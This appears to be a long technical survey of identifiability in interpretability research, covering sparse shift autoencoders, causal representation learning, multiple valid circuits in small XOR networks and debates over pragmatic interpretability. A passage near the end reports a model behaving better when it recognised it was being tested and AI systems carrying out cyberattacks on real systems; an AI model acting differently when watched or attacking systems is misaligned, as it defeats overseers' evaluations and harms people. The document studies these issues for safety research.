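The model was still complex after the interference was removed. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But about half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and tens of millions would still count as helpful under a stricter statistical test. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights,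 or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. That estimate doesn't account for the effects of removing many weights together.

Turner and colleagues think the problem is the units, and that a better measure of importance would not help much. The same computation might need far fewer connections if the units represented, for example, languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens.

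## Recovering concepts from paired texts

A sparse autoencoder comes with no guarantee that its features match the concepts behind a text. Causal representation learning (CRL) studies what would have to be true of the data for such a guarantee to hold. It assumes that unknown concepts c, such as a text's sentiment and topic, produce the observation x through an unknown process g:

x = g(c).

The researcher sees only x and tries to recover c. As with sparse features, the order and units of the concepts stay undetermined. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) point out in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that this holds even in a linear model with perfect interventions on each concept. The usual goal is therefore to recover c up to reordering and rescaling, so that every learned variable is a constant times one concept. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* also defines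 a weaker goal, blockwise recovery, in which each group of learned variables matches one group of concepts but may mix the concepts within it.

### Why unpaired observations are not enough

Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to identify the concepts, just as it wasn't enough to determine the right rotation of the axes. In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with any invertible remixing that the decoder can undo, even if it is nonlinear. A solution that blends speech and music may reconstruct the data as accurately as one that separates them.

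Requiring the learned variables to be statistically independent doesn't solve the problem. Let sentiment s and topic t be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u = (s + t)/√2 and w = (s − t)/√2.

Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly normal. The pair (u, w) therefore has the same distribution as (s, t), and no amount of data could favour one pair over the other. If g is linear, this problem arises only with normal distributions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if g can be nonlinear, many different sets of independent variables always fit the data. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for the deep generative models researchers were using to separate the factors behind images.

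CRL methods get around these results by adding information. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the main sources. Some methods use interventions on the hidden concepts, because if only sentiment changes, any resulting change in x must be due to sentiment. Others compare several environments, such as review sites with different mixes of opinion, or use pairs of observations that share some concepts. Still others restrict g or assume sparsity, for example that each concept directly affects few others over time.

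### Learning from differences

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applied the paired approach to language models. One of its examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase expresses five concepts, three of which differ between the phrases. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts differ or how many.

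The method works on embeddings, here the residual stream at the last token after the final layer. It assumes that concepts combine linearly, z = Ac, so each concept adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the embedding z. A language model may represent far more concepts than z has dimensions, in which case even someone who knew A couldn't solve for c. Subtracting one embedding from the other helps because the concepts that stay the same cancel. If V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, the difference is

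δz = A(V) δc(V),

where δc(V) lists the changes in those concepts and A(V) contains only their vectors.

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) has an encoder r that estimates the concept changes from δz and a decoder q that rebuilds δz from them. Both are linear apart from added constants. Training solves

minimise the average of ‖δz − q(r(δz))‖²,

subject to: average number of nonzero entries in r(δz) ≤ β.

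Gradient descent can't optimize a count of nonzero values, so in practice the constraint limits the sum of absolute values instead. If training succeeds, each column of the decoder is a steering vector that changes one concept when added to an activation.

### The theorem and its proof

Joshi and colleagues prove that the solution recovers the concept changes up to order and scale under these assumptions:

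- Embeddings are linear in the concepts.
- The vectors of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V can't contain more concepts than z has dimensions.
- The changes in the data span all the dimensions of V.
- For every concept in V, each of the others changes in some pair where that concept stays the same.
- Among pairs in which the same concepts change, the sizes of the changes vary continuously and follow no exact linear relation.

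The theorem also requires the SSAE to have one learned variable per concept in V, and β to equal the true average number of concepts that change.

The proof starts from the fact that the true concept vectors reconstruct every difference perfectly and satisfy the constraint. Every best solution must therefore have zero error too, and this forces

r(δz) = M δc(V)

for some invertible matrix M. Reconstruction can establish no more than this, because any invertible M gives zero error.

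Sparsity then narrows down M. Each learned variable is a weighted sum of changes in certain concepts, and because the sizes of these changes vary continuously, the sum is almost never zero if any of those concepts changed. Since M is invertible, we can match each learned variable with a different concept that appears in its sum. The variable is then nonzero at least as often as its matched concept changes, so the total count of nonzero variables can't be lower than the true count of concept changes. The constraint is met only if the two counts are equal, so each variable must be zero whenever its matched concept stays the same. But every other concept changes in some of those pairs, so no other concept can appear in the sum. This counting argument comes from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues.

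Classical theorems about sparse dictionaries require the dictionary's vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Joshi and colleagues consider this unrealistic for language models, where concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. Their theorem allows the vectors to point in similar directions but requires more varied pairs of texts.

### When sentiment and topic come apart

Suppose changing sentiment by s adds s(2, 1) to an embedding, and changing topic by t adds t(1, 2). In a third of the pairs only sentiment changes, in a third only topic changes, and in the rest both change. On average, (1 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33 of the true variables s and t are nonzero per pair. The mixtures s + t and s − t also reconstruct every difference, but both are nonzero in practically every pair, so their average is about 2. Setting β to 1.33 excludes these mixtures, so the SSAE must recover the directions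 (2, 1) and (1, 2).

If sentiment and topic both change in every pair, by independent amounts, the true average is 2 changed variables per pair, and mixtures of the two also meet the sparsity constraint. The SSAE may return the separate directions, (2, 1) for sentiment and (1, 2) for topic, or the mixtures (3, 3) and (1, −1). Adding (3, 3) to an activation raises both variables, and adding (1, −1) raises sentiment while lowering topic. If the two variables instead always change by equal amounts, every difference lies along (3, 3), and a single variable describes the data perfectly. In both cases, more pairs of the same kind can't show which directions are sentiment and topic.

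In an intermediate case, sentiment sometimes changes alone but topic never does. The pairs in which only sentiment changes are enough to identify its vector, (2, 1). The other learned vector could be (1, 2) or equally (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1), which changes the topic and also makes the text more negative. So the data can be good enough to steer sentiment but not topic.

A theorem that assumes unlimited data overstates how much rare exceptions help. Suppose only sentiment changes in 0.5% of pairs, only topic changes in another 0.5%, and both change in the rest. The true concepts then average 1.99 changes per pair, compared with 2 for the mixtures. That difference is enough in principle to identify the true concepts, but an imperfectly trained SSAE could easily miss it.

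The assumption that sizes are continuous also matters. If every change in the first example has size 1 and the same sign, the differences are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), which occur equally often. Any two of these vectors then describe the data equally sparsely. Some of the word lists in the experiments may be close to this case, since they consist of contrasts such as masculine and feminine, although embedding differences will vary somewhat from word to word.

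### Experiments on Gemma and Pythia

Joshi and colleagues trained SSAEs on embeddings from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between learned variables and known concepts under the best matching. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. The table compares SSAEs with public SAEs trained on large text collections and with linear probes, which have access to the concept labels.

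| Data | SSAE, Gemma | Public SAE, Gemma | Probe, Gemma | SSAE, Pythia | Public SAE, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Words differing in gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| English paired with French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
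| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The third row has the most striking result, because French and German are correlated concepts and the SAE mixes them in Gemma, but in Pythia the public SAE does almost as well as the SSAE. The first row barely tests whether the methods separate concepts, since only one concept varies. The word lists are also small, with roughly 100 to 200 pairs each. In fully synthetic data that meets the theorem's assumptions, the SSAE scored 0.993 with ten concepts, up to seven of which changed at once, while an affine baseline scored 0.769. The theorem's prediction therefore holds when its assumptions are met, and the lower scores on real text suggest that some of them fail there.

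SSAE vectors were also generally better for steering. An SSAE vector for "English to French" learned from words for occupations also worked well on words for household objects, while SAE vectors did no better than simple baselines. When Gemma continued sentences such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the SSAE's gender vector produced female pronouns at a lower strength than the SAE's vector did. But strong steering had side effects. At the highest strength, one continuation of a sentence about a physicist switched to Japanese.

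A higher recovery score doesn't always mean more accurate steering. When Joshi and colleagues gave the SSAE more variables than the number of concepts designed to vary, the MCC fell from between 0.93 and 0.99 to about 0.7, yet steering became more accurate. This is reassuring for practical use, because nobody knows the right number of variables for ordinary text, but the theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

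Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can easily get pairs by sampling any two texts from a collection. With a varied collection, however, V would include almost everything that texts can differ in and could easily exceed the number of dimensions, which is the problem subtraction was meant to avoid. The guarantee is more plausible when someone has chosen texts that differ in a limited number of ways, but that choice is a form of supervision even if nobody labels the concepts.

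### What other theorems recover

An SSAE recovers variables but not the causal graph between them. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove a weaker result about variables that needs no paired texts. A language model gives the next token y after text x a probability proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the text's final embedding and g(y) is a vector for the token (here g is part of the model, not the process that produces texts). The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). If two models always give the same probabilities, they agree on all these dot products. When the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) span the whole space, one can solve for f(x), and one model's embeddings turn out to be a fixed linear transformation of the other's. Marconato and colleagues extend this to models with different numbers of dimensions,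 or with dimensions they don't fully use, by first discarding the parts that can't affect the probabilities.

This helps explain why linear patterns appear in so many models. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, a linear transformation keeps them parallel in the other. But the transformation can mix every concept with every other, so the theorem doesn't recover individual concepts, and it doesn't involve a graph. It also assumes identical probabilities, which two separately trained models almost never have.

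Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, aim to recover both variables and graph from the order of tokens. They model the activations x(t) at one layer as

x(t) = A z(t),

z(t) = B z(t − 1) + M z(t) + ε(t).

Here z(t) contains the hidden concepts at token t, B describes how concepts at one token influence those at the next, M describes relations between concepts at the same token, and ε is noise. M must not contain loops. A longer version of the equation also includes influences from earlier tokens.

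The theorem shows that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if the distributions are smooth, the past influences the present in sufficiently varied ways, and the network of links is sparse. Sparse here means that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. The graph can also be recovered if any two linked concepts at the same token have different sets of causes at earlier tokens. The training loss adds the absolute sizes of ε, B and M to the reconstruction error. Song and colleagues model the noise with a Laplace distribution because normal noise would look the same after a rotation, as in the example of s and t.

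The method is meant to handle thousands of concepts, whereas earlier CRL methods typically handled dozens or hundreds. But an invertible linear map allows no more concepts than the activations have dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover superposition.

Causal minimality is the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) use it to recover individual concepts arranged in a hierarchy. In their model, a high-level concept is an effect of its parts. Wheels, a frame and handlebars count as a bicycle only in the right arrangement, so knowing that the image shows a bicycle makes the positions of the parts depend on one another. The theorem assumes that the links in this hierarchy are sparse and that the concepts at each level, together with independent noise, determine the image through a smooth invertible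 function. Kong and colleagues extracted concept graphs from text-to-image diffusion models, so their experiments aren't evidence about language models.

Zhang and colleagues show that data can determine both the concepts and their graph without interventions or pairing, if the concepts are on-or-off, each observed quantity depends on only a few of them, and some mild further conditions hold. The order of the concepts remains undetermined, and the result excludes some rare parameter values. Scale is no longer ambiguous, because an on-or-off variable has no unit. Their method for estimating the graph can still leave some arrows undirected, since different graphs can imply the same statistical independences. They tested it on educational assessments and synthetic images. Many concepts in text might suit this approach, but nobody has yet shown that a language model's activations meet its conditions.

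| Approach | Variables recovered | Graph recovered | Main source of extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoders | Those that change, up to order and scale | No | Pairs in which different concepts change |
| Next-token predictors | Only up to a linear mixture | No | Identical output probabilities |
| Concepts over time | Up to order and scale | Yes | Sparse links within and between tokens |
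| Causal minimality | Up to order and an invertible function of each | Yes, as a hierarchy | Sparse links between levels |
| On-or-off concepts | Up to order | Yes | Discreteness and sparse links to the data |

### Whether steering one concept leaves others alone

Mueller and colleagues tested several methods on text whose concepts they knew. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They trained SSAEs on random pairs of these sentences, which is a fair test of random pairing because only four concepts vary.

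Among the methods that don't use labels, SSAEs had the best or nearly the best MCC, although probes did better until the correlation reached about 0.9. The SSAEs' scores stayed level even at a correlation of 1.0, which Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts. That claim can't be right if the two values always change together, as the sentiment and topic example shows. The sentences may still have contained some separate changes, since the grammar was meant to keep sentiment evenly distributed outside science. The MCC is also an average over all four concepts, so it could hide a failure on the correlated pair.

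A second set of measures showed that most SAE features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Steering a single feature should therefore have a weak effect on its own concept and little effect on the others.

To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that best matched each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation, and used a probe on the final layer to measure the change in every value. They defined selectivity as

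(size of the effect on the intended value) / (total size of the effects on values of other concepts).

On Pythia with nearly uncorrelated concepts, the average selectivity was 0.84 for Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, and 0.29 for both SSAEs and standard SAEs. A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 changes the seven to nine other values by a total of about 3.4 times its intended effect, or a little under half the intended effect each on average. On Gemma, SSAEs scored 0.37 and Top-K SAEs 0.45. Some individual features had much higher selectivity.

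When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. Features can combine additively and still each affect more than one concept. This would happen if, for example, one feature raised sentiment by 1 and topic by 0.5, while another raised topic by 1 and sentiment by 0.5.

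These results are consistent with the SSAE theorem, because the MCC scores were well below 1 and the theorem guarantees clean steering vectors only for exact recovery. But they show that good correlation scores are a poor guide to how cleanly a feature will steer. Other work cited by Mueller and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output, which may be part of the reason. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

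### How much recovery a use needs

In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues propose that how fully the concepts must be recovered depends on the use. Yes-or-no classification needs only affine recovery, where the learned variables may be any invertible linear mixture of the concepts plus constants. For example, if the learned variables are u = s + t and w = s − t, where s is sentiment and t is another concept, a classifier can still compute sentiment as (u + w)/2.

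With the same mixture, changing one variable at a time cannot steer sentiment alone. Raising u by 1 while holding w fixed raises both sentiment and topic by 0.5. The SSAE paper notes more generally that a vector recovered only up to a linear mixture may change every concept in V. Someone who knew the mixture could undo it, but learning it requires pairs in which a single known concept changes.

Blockwise recovery may be enough for steering. Suppose two learned variables mix how positive a text is with how strongly it expresses its opinion, but neither contains any information about topic. Changing these two variables alters the sentiment in some way without altering the topic. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering each variable separately, because the edit must not affect even closely related variables. Joshi and colleagues present these as minimum requirements in theory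 and leave open which degree of recovery is enough in practice.

### Concepts in the data and variables in the network

Even perfectly recovering the concepts behind a text may not reveal how the network uses them. Suppose that sentiment (s) and topic (t) often change separately, but the later layers use only their sum, s + t. An SSAE correctly returns s and t, but neither matches the variable the network computes with. If the later layers ignored sentiment altogether, the SSAE would still recover it, because its training depends only on how the embeddings differ, not on how later layers use them.

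Successful steering doesn't close this gap. Joshi and colleagues' position paper describes a steering vector as a control handle, which may work through a route the model doesn't normally use, much like the misleading DAS direction in GPT-2's MLP. One way to check whether the model normally uses the information is to remove it and see what the model can no longer do. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who found the directions from which a probe could read a property, removed them and measured how much the model's performance changed. An interchange intervention is a more specific test of a hypothesised variable.

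The difference is clearest in the graphs that Song and colleagues recover. Their arrows connect concepts within one layer, either at the same token or from one token to the next. But in a transformer, activations at one layer don't cause other activations at that layer. When the text is fixed, changing layer 10 at one token can affect later tokens only from layer 11 onward. An arrow within layer 10 may correctly represent how one concept leads to another in text, and may help predict activations, but no intervention at layer 10 could confirm that one concept directly causes the other inside the network.

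## An XOR network small enough to list its explanations

Known-graph and latent-variable methods are hard to compare because researchers usually apply them to different models and tasks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran both on the same networks, which were small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. They wanted to know whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests, or several that contradict one another.

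The main example is a network that computes XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep. A network without a hidden layer can't compute XOR, so this one must compute intermediate values, such as whether both inputs are 1. To explain the network, a researcher has to work out what these values are and which neurons carry them.

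### Four searches

Méloux and colleagues started from the computation graph and searched for circuits, then for readings of each circuit. They ran each subgraph with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer as circuits. To read a circuit, they set a threshold for each neuron, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a logic gate that produces the neuron's values from those of its input neurons. A reading is valid if every neuron has such a gate.

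Starting from algorithms, they listed the 56 formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT and are shallow enough for this network. For a given formula, they tried assigning each intermediate value to different groups of neurons and measured the IIA, the share of swaps that have the predicted result. They call a mapping perfect if its IIA is 100%, and they counted the perfect mappings that also met a minimality condition.

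They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the search that started from algorithms, they tried only two hand-picked formulas and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total.

These totals don't show that starting from an algorithm narrows down the explanations better. The search from an algorithm covered two of the 56 formulas and only groups of whole neurons, whereas DAS also searches rotated directions. The tests also differed, since a mapping had to hold under swaps, while a reading only had to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

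### One circuit with two readings

An exhaustive search of a second XOR network of the same size found 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of these circuits. It has two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, and two in the second, R and S.

In the two readings compared here, P is 1 unless both inputs are 1, Q is 1 only if both inputs are 0, and R is 0 only if P is 1 and Q is 0. The readings differ over S and the output:

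- In the "not R" reading, S is 1 if P or Q is 1, and the output is the opposite of R. S has no influence on the output.
- In the "copy S" reading, S is 1 only if P is 1 and Q is 0, and the output is a copy of S. R has no influence on the output.

| Inputs | P | Q | R | S in the "not R" reading | S in the "copy S" reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
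| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings fit because the activation of S has three levels. It is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when they differ. The threshold is 0.777 in the "not R" reading, between the lower two levels, and 0.987 in the "copy S" reading, between the upper two.

The readings give the same output for every input but differ on which neuron determines it. Swapping activations between inputs could distinguish them, although the search for readings didn't include any swaps. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1), where R is 0 and S is 1, and replace R's activation with its activation from (1, 1), which counts as 1. The output should change to 0 if it is the opposite of R, but stay at 1 if it is a copy of S. It can't do both, so one of the readings must be wrong.

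Many of the 24 readings hardly differ. Four of them, including "copy S", use the same thresholds and the same gates in the hidden layers. Their gates for the output neuron differ only for combinations of R and S that no input produces. If we count two readings as different only when some neuron has a different value on some input, there are six readings instead of 24.

### How the counts change

As the width of the hidden layers grew from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

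Much of this growth comes from the larger number of candidates. A network of width 2 has 10 connections and one of width 5 has 40, so the number of subsets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. To keep the search manageable, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, so the true counts of readings are higher.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width 3 to compute several logic gates at once, with one output for each, the number of explanations instead fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently and rely on a smaller part of itself for each task. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks with the same neurons, but these models are also far wider.

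Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training isn't the source of the problem.

To test a larger network, they trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They could search only the small part from the first three-unit layer to the output, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits, but these differ only in the last few units. The experiment shows that a tiny network still has many circuits when its inputs come from real images, but it gives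 no information about the larger layers.

### What the counts prove

Perfect accuracy and perfect IIA don't guarantee a unique explanation. One counterexample is enough to show this, and these networks provide thousands. But the counts are a poor measure of how many serious rivals there are, because a circuit and the same circuit with one superfluous connection count as two.

The algorithms can also be more alike than they look. In the second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, and all four check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Two of them differ only in that some 0s and 1s are exchanged. The other two add a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. The explanations differ more substantially in location, because the value for "at least one input is 1" could be assigned to either of two neurons in the first hidden layer.

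The test for circuits was also lenient. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit alone and checked only whether its answers were right, not whether the rest of the network could do the task without it. Apart from the noise, XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit can respond to them in only 16 ways, one of which is correct. A wrong circuit has many more chances to fail on a language task with thousands of prompts. Still, the competing IOI circuits in GPT-2 suggest that the problem persists in language models, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects it to vanish at scale should show why.

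### Stricter tests

IIA allows a mapping to ignore neurons that affect the output. Méloux and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction is stricter. It requires an explanation to cover every state of the network, and a researcher must give a causal reason for leaving out a component. If two neurons both carry the value "at least one input is 1", a researcher who mapped that value to one of them would have to account for the other. Two rival mappings could then become one explanation that includes both neurons.

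In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to identify a single explanation. A follow-up position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describes an example with two equally small explanations that turn into each other under a symmetry of the network, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

Making the network itself sparser doesn't help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also trained small MLPs on Boolean tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, and wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits, so a long list of circuits can consist of variations on one mechanism.

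### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If many explanations are variations on a few, it would help to have a test of whether two of them are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one that doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they do the following:

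1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside the circuit for the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how similar the models' activations are, meaning how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat this *n* times and let *s* be the number of checks, out of 2*n*, in which the model was closer to its own variant.

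The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten repetitions give 20 checks. If each model is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, s = 20 and the score is 0. If this happens in half of the checks, s = 10 and the score is 1, because we then can't distinguish the other model from a variant by their activations.

The first test of the measure used models with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 transformers made for each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore reflects how similar the algorithms are, which a list of circuits doesn't.

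On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies in which GPT-2 small and medium shared one circuit and the Pythia models shared a different one. Sun and Toneva suggest that a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with the same interpretation. But models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, and either similarity could make their activations alike. The experiment with known algorithms is better evidence because its models varied in architecture.

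Sun and Toneva also compared next-token prediction in GPT-2 with naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which arguably depend more on grammar than on meaning. The overall figure of 0.48 is higher than the average for two different ways of sorting and is hard to interpret.

The method can't determine which circuit is right, because it starts from one. To make a variant, a researcher has to know which components are unimportant for the task. If a model has several good circuits, a component missing from one may be essential to another.

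### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that explanations don't need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions, so they don't have to choose between them. The analogy doesn't fit the two readings of the XOR circuit, because they make different predictions about what happens if someone changes R.

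In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for judging this kind of research by its usefulness. They announced that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, which still seemed far out of reach. It would instead work on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure its progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a clear measure of success.

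Their main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful even if other vectors would have worked as well or better.

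The DeepMind team also drew on its experience of improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. It had judged them mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but Nanda and colleagues think they learned more from testing them on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and this was mostly false. They don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time. In the comments, one critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around a foreseeable use.

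Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may make problems harder to catch by reading their output. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have seriously misbehaved, including through cyberattacks on real people and systems, and researchers need to find out why.

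Joshi and colleagues accept that steering vectors and probes can be useful, but argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite methods that worked at first and then failed, such as edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question, and the poor performance of SAE classifiers on new data. The DeepMind team took this poor performance as a lesson in the value of proxy tasks, whereas Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which did not determine which features should generalise.

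Both sides have a point, because a researcher needs to know which explanation is right for some purposes but not others. Either reading of the XOR circuit predicts the output for all four inputs, but disabling the behaviour by fixing one neuron requires knowing whether to fix R or S. Even a unique explanation may fail on new inputs, because the network may handle them by a mechanism that was inactive in every test. In practice, the choice between the remaining explanations matters when they disagree about the case at hand. A proxy task can help show whether they do, if it resembles that case closely enough.

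The question is hardest to avoid in investigations like Anthropic's. A monitor only has to predict bad behaviour, and several different monitors might do that equally well. But an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real system has to find the actual cause, because two explanations that fit the incident equally well could require different fixes.

### How papers word their claims

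Two audits have examined whether published claims go beyond their evidence. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's three rungs of association, intervention and counterfactuals to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they described a patching result as "the circuit", which implies there is only one. In 12.4% the gap was two rungs, as when a claim that the model "encodes" something rested on a probe's success.

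The figure depends on how one reads these words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information, and by "the circuit" they may mean only the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims that were too strong only because of such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". Claude Opus 4.5 did the original annotation, and agreement was only moderate when seven language models classified the claims again. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

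Lin and Liu extended their review from ten papers to 30 and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. The larger review is weak evidence, because the two people who coded the papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, which usually wouldn't reveal a section in the body of a paper. The original review of ten papers is better evidence because it also searched the main text.

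Lin and Liu also counted how many of the 30 papers treat a good score, such as faithfulness or IIA, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify it. They found 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. In the XOR network, all 85 circuits had perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone could not distinguish between them. Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They concede that these statements could become boilerplate.

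### Explanations as statistical estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, much as a statistician treats an average computed from a survey. A researcher first specifies a set of questions about the network and how often each one comes up, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions *q*:

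L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The best explanation has the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation reaches that minimum, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. IIA fits this scheme because it equals 1 − L when the questions are swaps and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

Suppose the questions are the XOR circuit's outputs for the four possible inputs. Both readings of the circuit have a risk of 0, so the task isn't identifiable, and collecting more data on these questions wouldn't separate the readings. If we add the swap of R as a fifth question, as likely as each of the others, the reading that gets it wrong has a risk of 1/5 and the other still has 0.

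*The Dead Salmons* gives two reasons for this kind of failure. Sometimes the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data, as with an unrestricted alignment map, and the researcher should restrict them. In other cases the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and the researcher should ask more questions, usually with more specific interventions. Swaps, for example, distinguish explanations better than ablations do.

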